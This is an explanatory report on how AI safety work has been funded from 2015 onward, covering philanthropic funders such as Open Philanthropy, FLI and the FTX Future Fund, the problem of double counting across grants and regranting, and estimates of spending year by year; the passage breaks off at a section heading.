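# Who pays for AI safety: the changing mix of funding sources, 2015 to 2026

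## What counts as AI safety money and who supplies it

AI safety work aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model will deceive its users, and some is policy work on how companies and states should handle the most capable systems. The money goes mainly to salaries and compute, the computing power needed to train, study and run AI models. This report examines who has paid for this work since 2015, and in what proportions.

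The money comes from four kinds of source:

- Philanthropy, meaning foundations, grantmaking funds and individual donors, pays for nonprofit research groups, training programmes, independent researchers and some university teams.
- Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), pay mostly for their own safety staff and the compute those staff use.
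- Governments pay for research grants and for safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.
- Universities pay, out of their general funds, for professors' salaries, doctoral places and facilities that outside grants do not cover.

Nobody keeps a common set of accounts for all four. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, has made a partial attempt with Trace, a database of donations compiled from public grant records. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of Trace's subject labels and that the totals for funders who do not report are its best guesses. Trace covers only donations, so it excludes lab payrolls. Calculating each source's share of the whole field's funding requires combining figures that different people collected for different purposes, which causes most of the disagreement between published totals.

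### Narrow and broad senses

In its narrow sense, "AI safety" covers only work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, such as from systems that act outside human control or help someone build a biological weapon. The broad sense also includes related work on robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile), fairness, security and content moderation. From here on, "AI safety" has the narrow sense unless otherwise noted.

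The choice between the narrow and broad definitions can easily double a total. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide up their compute, and they illustrate the format with invented numbers. Their example company uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable and 21% to serve customers, and leaves 7% idle. Another 4% goes to research that adds very little to the models' abilities, and 4% to safeguard classifiers, which are automated monitors that check for misuse. A reader could reasonably put safety at 4% of the company's compute by counting only the research, or at 8% by including the monitors. Some monitors fit the narrow definition, such as one that blocks questions about growing a dangerous pathogen, while others, such as one that catches spam, fit only the broad one.

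Safety's percentage also depends on what it is a share of. Dean and Larsen's 4% is a share of all the company's compute. The same research takes 4 parts in 68, or about 6%, of R&D compute (the compute a lab uses for research and development), which excludes customer use and idle machines. Anthropic also used R&D compute as its base when it estimated safety's share at about 6% for one week of July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Reading that figure as a share of all the company's compute would overstate the safety share.

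It is harder to separate safety work from capabilities work, which makes models more able, because much research does both. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* on grants made by the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund that supports work on AI, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-run future. One $40,000 grant helped two researchers turn their work into academic papers on activation addition, a way of steering a language model by changing its internal state while it runs. The fund's managers worried that better steering would also make models more valuable commercially and so speed up AI development. They made the grant anyway and recorded it as support for safety research.

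Dean and Larsen's rule could count the compute behind such a project as capabilities, because it covers any compute that advances capabilities, even if the work also helps safety. The rule is strict because it is meant to let outsiders check whether a company has really slowed down, and a company under that kind of limit would be tempted to relabel its work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take the same approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track an activity's real effect on capabilities, and they would rather label a harmless activity as capabilities work than let a harmful one through. A grantmaker describing its own portfolio is under no such pressure, so a dollar total from funders and a compute share from labs may rest on quite different ideas of safety, even where both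 use the narrow sense.

Sorting grants by subject raises similar but smaller problems. The Long-Term Future Fund's total includes money for other risks, such as a $17,000 stipend for research on the security of new biotechnology. Thirteen grantees, who together received $529,819, asked the fund not to publish any report on their grants. Their grants make up about a tenth of what the fund paid out over the period, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that money went to AI safety.

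### Payers and performers

The payer supplies the money, and the performer is the organisation that does the work. If a foundation gives a university $1 million to study how AI systems fail, the foundation is the payer and the university is the performer. The $1 million appears under philanthropy in a table of payers and under universities in a table of performers. Both tables are correct, but adding the philanthropy figure from the first to the university figure from the second counts the same money twice.

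Now suppose the university continues to pay the professor's $200,000 annual salary from its general funds. The university is both payer and performer for that money, and only that money belongs in the university column of a table of payers. The distinction matters for universities because others fund much of the safety work done on campuses. A frontier lab that employs its own safety team is also both payer and performer, while a lab that gives a grant to a professor is only the payer. A count of papers, or of researchers by employer, is therefore not enough on its own to show who pays for AI safety.

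Some grants pass through a fiscal sponsor, which receives and administers money for people or projects that have no charity of their own. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $121,575 through the fiscal sponsor Ashgro to support Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Someone reading Ashgro's accounts could easily mistake it for a sizeable AI safety organisation or a funder.

### Commitments, disbursements, budgets and equity

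Published figures for AI safety money measure at least four things. A commitment is money a funder has announced or promised, often for several years. A disbursement is money a funder paid out in a given year. A budget is what an organisation doing the work spends or plans to spend in a year, whatever the source. An equity investment is money paid for a share in a company by investors who expect a return.

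Grant pledges, grant payments, investments and spending cannot be added together, as a hypothetical example shows. In one year, a foundation promises a nonprofit $6 million over three years and pays the first $1.5 million. The nonprofit spends $4 million that year, including the $1.5 million. Investors also put $10 million into a safety start-up that year, and the start-up spends $2 million of it on safety research by year's end and keeps the rest in the bank.

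| Figure | Amount published | New safety spending that year |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the nonprofit | $6 million | none beyond the budget below |
| Disbursement to the nonprofit | $1.5 million | none beyond the budget below |
| Budget of the nonprofit | $4 million | $4 million |
| Equity investment in the start-up | $10 million | $2 million |
| Sum | $21.5 million | $6 million |

A newspaper could report any of the four amounts accurately, and their sum would still be more than three times what anyone spent.

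Funders can pay out less than they commit for ordinary reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund is small, makes short grants and keeps good records. From May 2023 to March 2024 its managers recommended $6,290,550 in grants, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the fund paid out $5,363,105, about 15% less. It accepted 159 applications and paid 141 grants in that period. When a larger funder announces a five- or ten-year programme, the gap in any single year can be far wider, and it may take years to learn how much of the commitment was paid.

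Budgets, unlike announcements, describe real spending, but a nonprofit's budget is funded largely by grants. Adding research groups' budgets to the totals of the foundations that support them therefore counts those grants twice. Budgets are most useful as a check. If the grants that funders report giving to an organisation come to much less than it spends, some payer is missing from the list.

Equity is the worst fit for a count of AI safety money. Goodfire, a start-up that builds tools for looking inside AI models, raised $50 million in one round from investors who, unlike donors or governments, hope to make a profit. The company may spend some of the money on sales staff or product design, and may spread it over several years. It seems fairer to list equity in a separate column and to count a start-up's spending on safety research only where someone has estimated it. Disbursements are the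 best of the four measures for calculating each source's yearly share, because they come closest to the money that reached researchers that year.

### Regranting and the Long-Term Future Fund

Disbursement totals can still count the same dollar twice. This happens when one funder passes on money it received from another, which is called regranting.

The Long-Term Future Fund shows how adding up funders' totals can count the same money twice. It raises money from the public and from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. If Open Philanthropy gave the fund $3.1 million in 2023 and the fund granted all of it onward, both funders' totals for the year would include that money. Adding the totals would count it as $6.2 million, though researchers would have received $3.1 million.

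In principle, the correction is simply to add up what every funder on the list paid out and subtract what they paid each other. If Open Philanthropy paid out $50 million (an invented figure) and the fund paid out $5 million, the combined total is $50 million plus $5 million minus the $3.1 million paid between them, or $51.9 million.

In practice, the $3.1 million in the example is hard to trace. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists a February 2023 grant of $3.15 million to Effective Altruism Funds, the organisation that then housed the Long-Term Future Fund. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) Of that grant, $150,000 was for running costs and $3 million was for regranting through two funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund,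 which supports the movement itself. This grant alone therefore could not have given the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* entry for May 2023 lists another $3.37 million, and a December grant added $5,026,513, both for operating costs and the same two funds. The three grants total about $11.5 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund's share could be more or less than $3.1 million.

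Open Philanthropy also listed the December grant of $5,026,513 on its own website, so a researcher who merged the two databases without removing duplicates would count it twice and record over $10 million.

Whether the regranted money gets counted twice also depends on how the tally treats Open Philanthropy's categories. Open Philanthropy filed the February grant under growing the effective altruism community, which was a separate category from AI safety. A tally of only the AI safety grants therefore leaves this money out, and it is correct to add the Long-Term Future Fund's AI grants in full. A tally of everything Open Philanthropy spent on long-term risks already includes the money, so adding the fund's grants counts it twice unless the transfer is subtracted. This is perhaps why careful people still arrive at different totals.

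According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) grant report, Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Only about 55% of what the fund received that year was therefore new money for a list that already includes Open Philanthropy's support.

The fund's managers tried to reduce that dependence with a matching scheme, which makes double counting worse for a while. Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that small donors gave, up to $3.5 million, and Zhang and colleagues report that donors used up the whole offer. That took $1.75 million from small donors, so the scheme brought in $5.25 million. Adding Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million to the fund's $5.25 million gives $8.75 million, which is two-thirds too high because it counts Open Philanthropy's money twice. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, later wrote on Manifund that the fund had paid out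 the matching money to projects, along with donations it received through Manifund. A dollar given through Manifund passes through two intermediaries, so it can be counted three times, in the records of the original donor, Manifund and the fund.

All these transfers run from one philanthropic funder to another, so including them overstates both total funding and philanthropy's share relative to the other three sources.

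Better bookkeeping can remove a double count, but two problems are harder to fix. First, frontier labs seldom publish what they spend on safety. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, broke down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, its categories were R&D compute, other compute, staffing and everything else, with none for safety. Second, researchers disagree about who counts as a safety researcher, which affects the dollar figures because the usual way to estimate a lab's safety spending is to multiply a headcount by a cost per person.

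## 2014 to 2016: first grants and first estimates

In 2014 two small institutes did almost all the work on AI safety, spending a total of about $1.75 million. That figure comes from Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017), which gives yearly estimates for 2014 to 2016 and a forecast for 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on the mathematics of making very capable AI systems reliable. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied longer-range strategic questions.

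### Two institutes with different payers

MIRI relied on donations. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014, according to its *2014 review* (2015). Investor Peter Thiel's foundation gave about $250,000. Edwin Evans, Rick Schwall and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn together provided $200,000 in matching funds, and Jed McCaleb gave about $105,000 in the cryptocurrency Ripple. These five donors supplied about 45% of the year's contributions.

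MIRI raised more than it spent in 2014. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes tax data, reports that MIRI had revenue of $1,127,845 that year, after an investment loss, and that its net assets rose by $180,058. That implies spending of about $948,000, which matches the $0.95 million in Farquhar's estimate.

FHI relied much less on a few rich donors than the common picture of the field suggests. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), FHI's academic manager said that it had a budget of about £700,000 a year and that industry and academic funders supplied more than 80% of it through two large projects. The industry money seems to have come from the insurer Amlin, FHI's partner in a programme on systemic risk, rather than from AI companies.

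Some of FHI's support could count as either university funding or philanthropy. The Oxford Martin School, a part of the university, funded FHI from its start in 2005 until 2015, according to the school's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). But that money came out of a gift to Oxford of more than £70 million from the philanthropist James Martin, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

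FHI also worked on subjects other than AI, so Farquhar counted only $0.80 million of its £700,000 (about $1.17 million at the exchange rate in Beckstead's notes). If industry and academic funders covered 80% of that part too, they paid about $0.64 million, or 37% of the field's costs in 2014. The true share may be lower, since a private donor funded the fellowship of Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's AI researchers.

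### Musk's gift and the first competitive grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy.

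FLI ran an open competition for the first part of the gift. Researchers at universities and other nonprofits could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, or up to $1.5 million for a new centre (Future of Life Institute, *Grants RFP Overview*, 2015). FLI's president reported that about 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million (Tegmark, *AI grant results*, 2015). Roughly a quarter reached a second stage, and FLI named 37 winners in July.

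Universities received 29 of the 37 awards listed in Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Thirty-two of the awards were project grants, which ranged from $20,000 to $342,727 with a median of about $130,000. The largest project grant went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for work on aligning AI systems with human values. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 to study how a learning system can detect something unfamiliar. Four other grants paid for conferences and training. The remaining award, $1.5 million for a strategy centre under Bostrom, was more than a fifth of the total. Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes this award as a joint grant to FHI and the Cambridge centre.

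These were small sums even for academic research. Open Philanthropy, which had added money to the round, later wrote that many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy criticised this in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) for pushing budgets down. FLI also capped overheads at 15%. Universities or other funders may well have covered part of the real cost, which a tally of FLI's grants would miss.

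Several different figures describe the size of this programme:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $11 million | FLI's headline, apparently $7 million in awards plus $4 million held back for later |
| $10 million | Musk's promise |
| $7.1 million | Total awards, according to FLI's annual report |
| $6.7 million | Sum of the 37 awards listed in the same report |
| $6.5 million | Total awards, according to FLI's current web page |
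| $2.6 million | Payments to grantees in 2015 |

The highest figure, $11 million, comes from the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, and the $6.5 million comes from its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The lowest, about $2.6 million, is the 89% of the institute's $2.9 million in 2015 spending that went to grants. Only $6 million of Musk's $10 million gift was available for this round, at $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined amount. Counting Musk's whole gift under 2015 would overstate that year's grant payments almost fourfold.

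The round also created an early case of regranting. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reports $1,584,109 in contributions for the year, including $166,943 from FLI. MIRI also administered a $36,750 award that FLI listed under a Cambridge researcher. Thiel, one of MIRI's main early donors, stopped giving to it that year.

Some of the round's grants went to work outside AI safety in the narrow sense. Heather Roff at the University of Denver received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Webb at Stanford received $76,318 for work on the economic transition to AI. After the round, Open Philanthropy was somewhat more worried that academics might present work they would have done anyway as safety research, but it did not say which projects, if any, it had in mind.

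### How Farquhar counted

Farquhar wanted to know how much the field spent each year, regardless of what funders had announced, so the estimate starts from the budgets of organisations doing the work. It includes only projects that identified themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field pointed out to Farquhar as such. It excludes near-term AI policy, and work on verification or transparency that computer scientists did for other reasons. This is close to the narrow sense of AI safety, though it depends on how people described themselves.

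Some organisations worked on AI safety only part of the time. For these, Farquhar estimated a fraction from the mix of projects and counted only that fraction of the budget. Under this rule an institute that spent $1 million, with about three-tenths of its projects on AI safety, would add $300,000 to the total. (These numbers are invented.)

Farquhar spread FLI's grants over several years, because money takes months to get through a university's administration. Farquhar assumed that grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. This is why the round that FLI announced in July 2015 barely affects that year's total. The percentages are based on aggregate data and will be wrong for individual projects.

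Companies published no usable figures, so Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and others outside the companies, how much time people spent on safety, and multiplied the answer by $300,000 per researcher per year. The $300,000 was meant to include overheads and compute, and Farquhar called it very loose.

To avoid double counting, Farquhar listed Bostrom's new centre under FHI, where the work happened, and left it out of FLI's spending. He acknowledges that some regranted money may still have been counted twice.

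### The totals and industry's share

The estimated spending, in millions of dollars, was as follows:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work in universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Technical work in companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical work in nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Strategy research | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
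| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| Companies' share | 0% | 21% | 24% |

Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, but the individual lines are less reliable than this pattern suggests. For example, the article's text on 2016 gives the growth of strategy budgets as about 20%, while its table shows them rising from $0.93 million to $1.50 million, or 61%.

The estimate for companies, $1.60 million, is the weakest. At $300,000 each, that pays for 5.3 researchers for a full year. Farquhar thought that Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents on safety at the end of 2016, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5. Most of DeepMind's had arrived right at the end of the year, so the companies probably got fewer than 5.3 researcher-years of work in 2016. If the cost per person is right, $1.60 million looks a little high.

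The assumed cost per person affects the estimate more. At $600,000, companies would have spent $3.2 million in 2016, or 39% of a larger total. At $150,000, their share would fall to 14%. Companies seem to have paid for a substantial minority of the work by 2016, but 24% is much too precise.

### Who did the work and who paid for it

The university line in Farquhar's table shows spending at universities, and nearly all of the 2016 money came from Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI's grants. Twenty of FLI's awards, totaling about $3.16 million, went to technical work at universities and similar research institutes. Farquhar's schedule puts 37% of that, or $1.17 million, in 2016. The university line for that year is $1.22 million, so FLI's grants make up about 96% of it.

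The same approach roughly divides the full 2016 total by funder. FLI's round paid for about $2.4 million. That figure leaves out three awards on near-term law, weapons and jobs, which Farquhar's scope appears to exclude. MIRI's other donors paid for about $1.75 million, and companies spent $1.60 million on their own work. That leaves roughly $0.9 million, most of it at FHI. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that FHI's funding came mainly from academic grants.

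| 2016 | Where the work happened | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | $1.6 million (24%) | $1.6 million (24%) |
| Universities and academic funders | $2.9 million (44%) | $0.9 million (13%) |
| Nonprofits and philanthropic donors | $2.1 million (32%) | $4.1 million (63%) |

Universities did the largest share of the work in 2016 (44%), but they and the academic funders together paid for the smallest share (13%). The 44% includes FHI, which Farquhar's table lists under strategy research. The 13% is probably too low, because Farquhar counted most academic projects at the value of their grants, which leaves out any salaries that universities paid from their own funds.

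The 2015 division is simpler because Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees had not started spending. MIRI's supporters paid for about half of that year's $3.28 million, and companies paid for 21%. The other 28% went to strategy research, mostly at FHI, which had a mix of academic, corporate and private funding.

### When a researcher changes jobs

Several key researchers moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI around this time. Farquhar warned that such moves raise measured spending a good deal but may add little research, because companies pay so much more. Beckstead put the cost of an FHI researcher at about £77,000 (around $128,000) a year, including travel and support. If that researcher joined DeepMind, the estimate would count them at $300,000 a year, and the field's total would rise by $172,000 without anyone new working on safety. Farquhar thought the cost of a lightly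 funded nonprofit researcher could rise roughly tenfold after such a move.

The effect is large because the field was so small. Companies' spending rose by $0.9 million between 2015 and 2016, enough for three people at $300,000 each. Farquhar added that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, which would justify the higher cost. Dollar totals don't show how many researchers the money paid for or how valuable they were, so a rising company share in these years is weak evidence that companies were adding much research.

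### Two forecasts for 2017

The article gives two totals for 2017, $9.09 million in its main table and $10.5 million beside its charts. The charts include an assumed $1 million of spending by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills to AI researchers and others. The table leaves that line blank because the center's 2017 accounts were not yet public. The article does not explain the remaining difference of about $0.4 million.

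Farquhar called all the 2017 data a very loose guess. The forecast also left out FLI's next round of grants and a planned centre under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Farquhar saw a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the academic grants that supported both FHI and the FLI projects would end. FHI avoided it because Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures promised it up to £13.3 million that October.

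## 2017 to 2022: Open Philanthropy, a few other donors and the FTX collapse

In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to AI safety, all of it through FLI's grant round. In 2017 it awarded about $43 million, more than six times what the whole field had spent the year before. It was the field's largest grantmaker from then through 2022, and most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

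### Open Philanthropy's yearly totals

| Year | AI grants awarded | Largest grants in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | FLI's grant round, $1.2 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $5.6 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | OpenAI, $30 million |
| 2019 | at least $55 million | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55 million |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $38.9 million; Center for Human-Compatible AI, $12 million; Redwood Research, $9.4 million |
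| 2022 | $72.3 million | a group of alignment projects, $14.5 million; MIT, $13.3 million; Redwood Research, $10.7 million |

The totals for 2015 to 2017 and for 2021 come from one compilation of the grants. The 2022 total is the sum of 47 grants listed under AI for that year in Open Philanthropy's database. The 2019 figure is a minimum because it includes only the year's largest grant.

The compilation labels its series as technical safety, but the series seems to cover all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, including policy. By another count of the same database, AI grants totalled about $336 million through 2023, including about $46 million in 2023. The rows above plus 2023 come to $306 million. If the 2021 total left out the $38.9 million for a policy centre, adding it back would take the sum past $336 million even without any grants from 2018 or 2020. If the series does include policy,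 the 2018 and 2020 grants and the smaller grants of 2019 total about $30 million, and Open Philanthropy awarded about $290 million by the end of 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gave the running total in 2025 as more than $450 million, from over 320 grants.

Anyone repeating the exercise should avoid the downloadable version of the database, because only three grants in it carried the AI label, according to *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants. The website labelled the AI grants correctly but shows only public grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which uses the same records for more recent years, says that the total of non-public grants is unknown.

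The yearly totals also vary a good deal. According to *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a straight line fitted to the inflation-adjusted totals for 2015 to 2021 rises by $9.3 million a year but accounts for only 42% of the variation. If there were no trend, chance would still produce a slope that steep about one time in nine.

Much of the year-to-year variation arises because Open Philanthropy records the full amount of a grant in the year of the award, even if the grantee will spend it over five years. The 2021 total therefore includes all $50.9 million of two multi-year grants. Spreading them evenly over their terms leaves about $15.4 million in 2021 and lowers the year's total to $46 million. Treating a five-year grant from 2019 the same way adds $11 million to 2021, so a fairer figure for the year is about $57 million. Other grants in the total may also have run for several years, so the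 true figure could differ.

### The OpenAI grant

The biggest distortion is in 2017, when one grant to OpenAI made up 69% of Open Philanthropy's AI total. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended the $30 million grant in March, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a nonprofit.

The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of that work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. Some of the money presumably paid for safety research, but there is no public record of how much.

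Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for influence. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Open Philanthropy thought that AI capable of transforming society might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. According to the grant page, OpenAI also had enough other income that Open Philanthropy would not be supplying too large a share of its budget.

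The page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI still listed Karnofsky as a board member in 2018, when it announced a wider group of funders.

The blogger Ben Hoffman objected to the grant in 2017. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, then OpenAI gained an endorsement as a safety project. Hoffman also counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The yearly totals support that, since Open Philanthropy awarded about $21 million from 2015 to the end of 2017, excluding OpenAI.

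Open Philanthropy's AI safety total for 2017 is $43.2 million if the OpenAI grant is counted in full, $23.2 million if only one year's instalment is counted, and $13.2 million if the grant is left out. The lowest figure is probably closest to what Open Philanthropy gave for safety in the narrow sense, since most of OpenAI's work was not on safety. It is better to list the grant separately, as a purchase of influence over a company that mostly built AI.

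### Grants that built institutions

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the whole amount under risks from advanced AI. A smaller grant followed in January 2021, and in August 2021 Open Philanthropy added $38.92 million over three years, particularly for work on security and AI. CSET announced that its total funding had passed $100 million. The two large grants come to $93.9 million, so the January 2021 grant must have been at least $6 million.

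CSET advises policymakers on emerging technologies and their implications for national and international security. Some of this work is AI safety in the narrow sense, and some is broader technology policy. Counting all of CSET's money as safety funding would overstate the total, but excluding it would miss some of the period's policy work on advanced AI. Counting half of the 2019 grant would add $27.5 million over five years, or $5.5 million a year.

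The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is a clearer case. Stuart Russell, who won the largest project grant in FLI's 2015 round, leads the center, which studies how to build AI systems that act in line with human values. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.6 million in August 2016 and renewed the grant in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* reproduces a note that Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024, so a total for 2021 calculated in 2022 may differ from one calculated today, even if both were added up correctly.

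Redwood Research, a nonprofit that started in 2021, depended on large donors from the beginning. It became known for work on AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to cause harm. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in August 2022. The FTX Future Fund, discussed below, gave it $6.6 million in July 2022. Open Philanthropy supplied three-quarters of the $26.7 million from these three grants. It had written on the OpenAI grant page that it was often reluctant to provide too high a share of a group's funding, and that it was less comfortable with its share at other AI grantees than at OpenAI. But there were so few other donors that it had little choice if it wanted those groups to grow.

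### Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and Buterin

Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's early donors, became the second regular source of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, began making grants in 2019. Several evaluators each estimate how much good every additional dollar would do at each applicant, and the fund combines their estimates to divide up the money. By one estimate, the fund has made about $53 million in AI safety grants since 2019, including about $30 million in 2023. That leaves at most $23 million for 2019 to 2022, or less than $6 million a year on average.

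Tallinn gave more than that. He has said that his public donations page omits about half of his giving, and that the amount he gives depends partly on cryptocurrency prices and on how easily he can sell what he owns. So his giving can change sharply from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

The Long-Term Future Fund was smaller still. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes its typical grants as $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. It had given about $10 million to AI safety by the end of 2023, including about $4.3 million that year, so it gave less than $6 million from 2017 to 2022. A good part of that came from Open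 Philanthropy. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $7.8 million to Effective Altruism Funds for regranting, which it filed under growing the effective altruism movement rather than under AI.

The largest gift of the period went to FLI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $600 million on paper, more than seven times Open Philanthropy's AI grants that year. Very little of it reached safety researchers in 2021. Selling so much of a coin tends to push its price down, and someone who made an informal estimate in 2023 assumed that FLI might get about $300 million and spend it over ten years, or $30 million a year. The same person doubted that FLI would spend nearly that much in 2024, and a later count of FLI's 2024 grant programmes came to about $5 million.

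Buterin's gift turned FLI from an organisation that passed on other people's donations into a funder with large reserves of its own. FLI set up a fellowship in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on existential risks from AI.

### The $40 million estimate for 2019

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours made an early estimate of the total from the whole group of donors. Its *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) puts funding for work on risks from AI at about $40 million in 2019. That was 10% of the $416 million it estimated for all causes linked to effective altruism, and less than a quarter of the amount for global health.

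80,000 Hours started its estimate with Open Philanthropy's grants database. It averaged the AI grants for 2017 to 2019, because the grants were large and often covered three or more years, and then made minor adjustments. For other donors, it added up the medium-sized donors it knew of, rounded the total up to $30 million a year for long-term causes and movement building combined, and split that among the areas based on its impressions. It called all the figures extremely rough and said it had not checked them with the people involved.

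The table of grants above allows a partial check of the $40 million estimate. Open Philanthropy awarded $43.2 million in 2017 and at least $55 million in 2019, so it averaged at least $32.7 million a year over the three years even if it gave nothing in 2018. That is more than four-fifths of the estimate, which leaves perhaps $7 million a year from everyone else. Averaged over the three years, the OpenAI and CSET grants account for about $28 million of the estimate. Leaving out OpenAI and counting only half of CSET's money would reduce the estimate to about $21 million.

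The estimate also covers only donors who gave explicitly as effective altruists. It leaves out company payrolls, government grants and university salaries, so it is not a total for the field. The same article gives a larger AI figure of $83 million, which adds $43 million for the work of about 430 people, valued at $100,000 each for a year's work. The $83 million is not a funding total either, because nobody actually paid the added $43 million and grants already covered some of those people's salaries. 80,000 Hours warned that its value for a year's work could be wrong by a factor of ten.

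### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the field seemed likely to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

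It moved quickly. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, through three channels:

| Channel | Grants | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Staff choices | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

(The rows do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures.) AI received 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Projects to expand effective altruism received $34 million and biological risks about $30 million, both more than AI.

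The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. They recommended grants, and the fund's staff usually reviewed and approved each one within 72 hours. The fund paid the recipients directly, so this kind of regranting does not lead to double counting, but its $15 million grant to Longview Philanthropy can be counted twice because Longview used the money to make its own grants.

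Estimates of the fund's AI safety grants differ. The fund's own June summary gives $20 million. Grants to named recipients from February to August add up to $18.7 million, while an estimate from the fund's grants database for the same months is about $32 million. The June summary and the database estimate differ because they cover different periods, and Redwood's $6.6 million grant in July explains more than half of the gap. The $18.7 million total is probably lower because it leaves out grants that the compiler could not match to a named recipient. The $32 million figure is the best estimate of what the fund awarded to AI safety, but like the other two, it counts awards rather than money paid to recipients.

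### What the $160 million refers to

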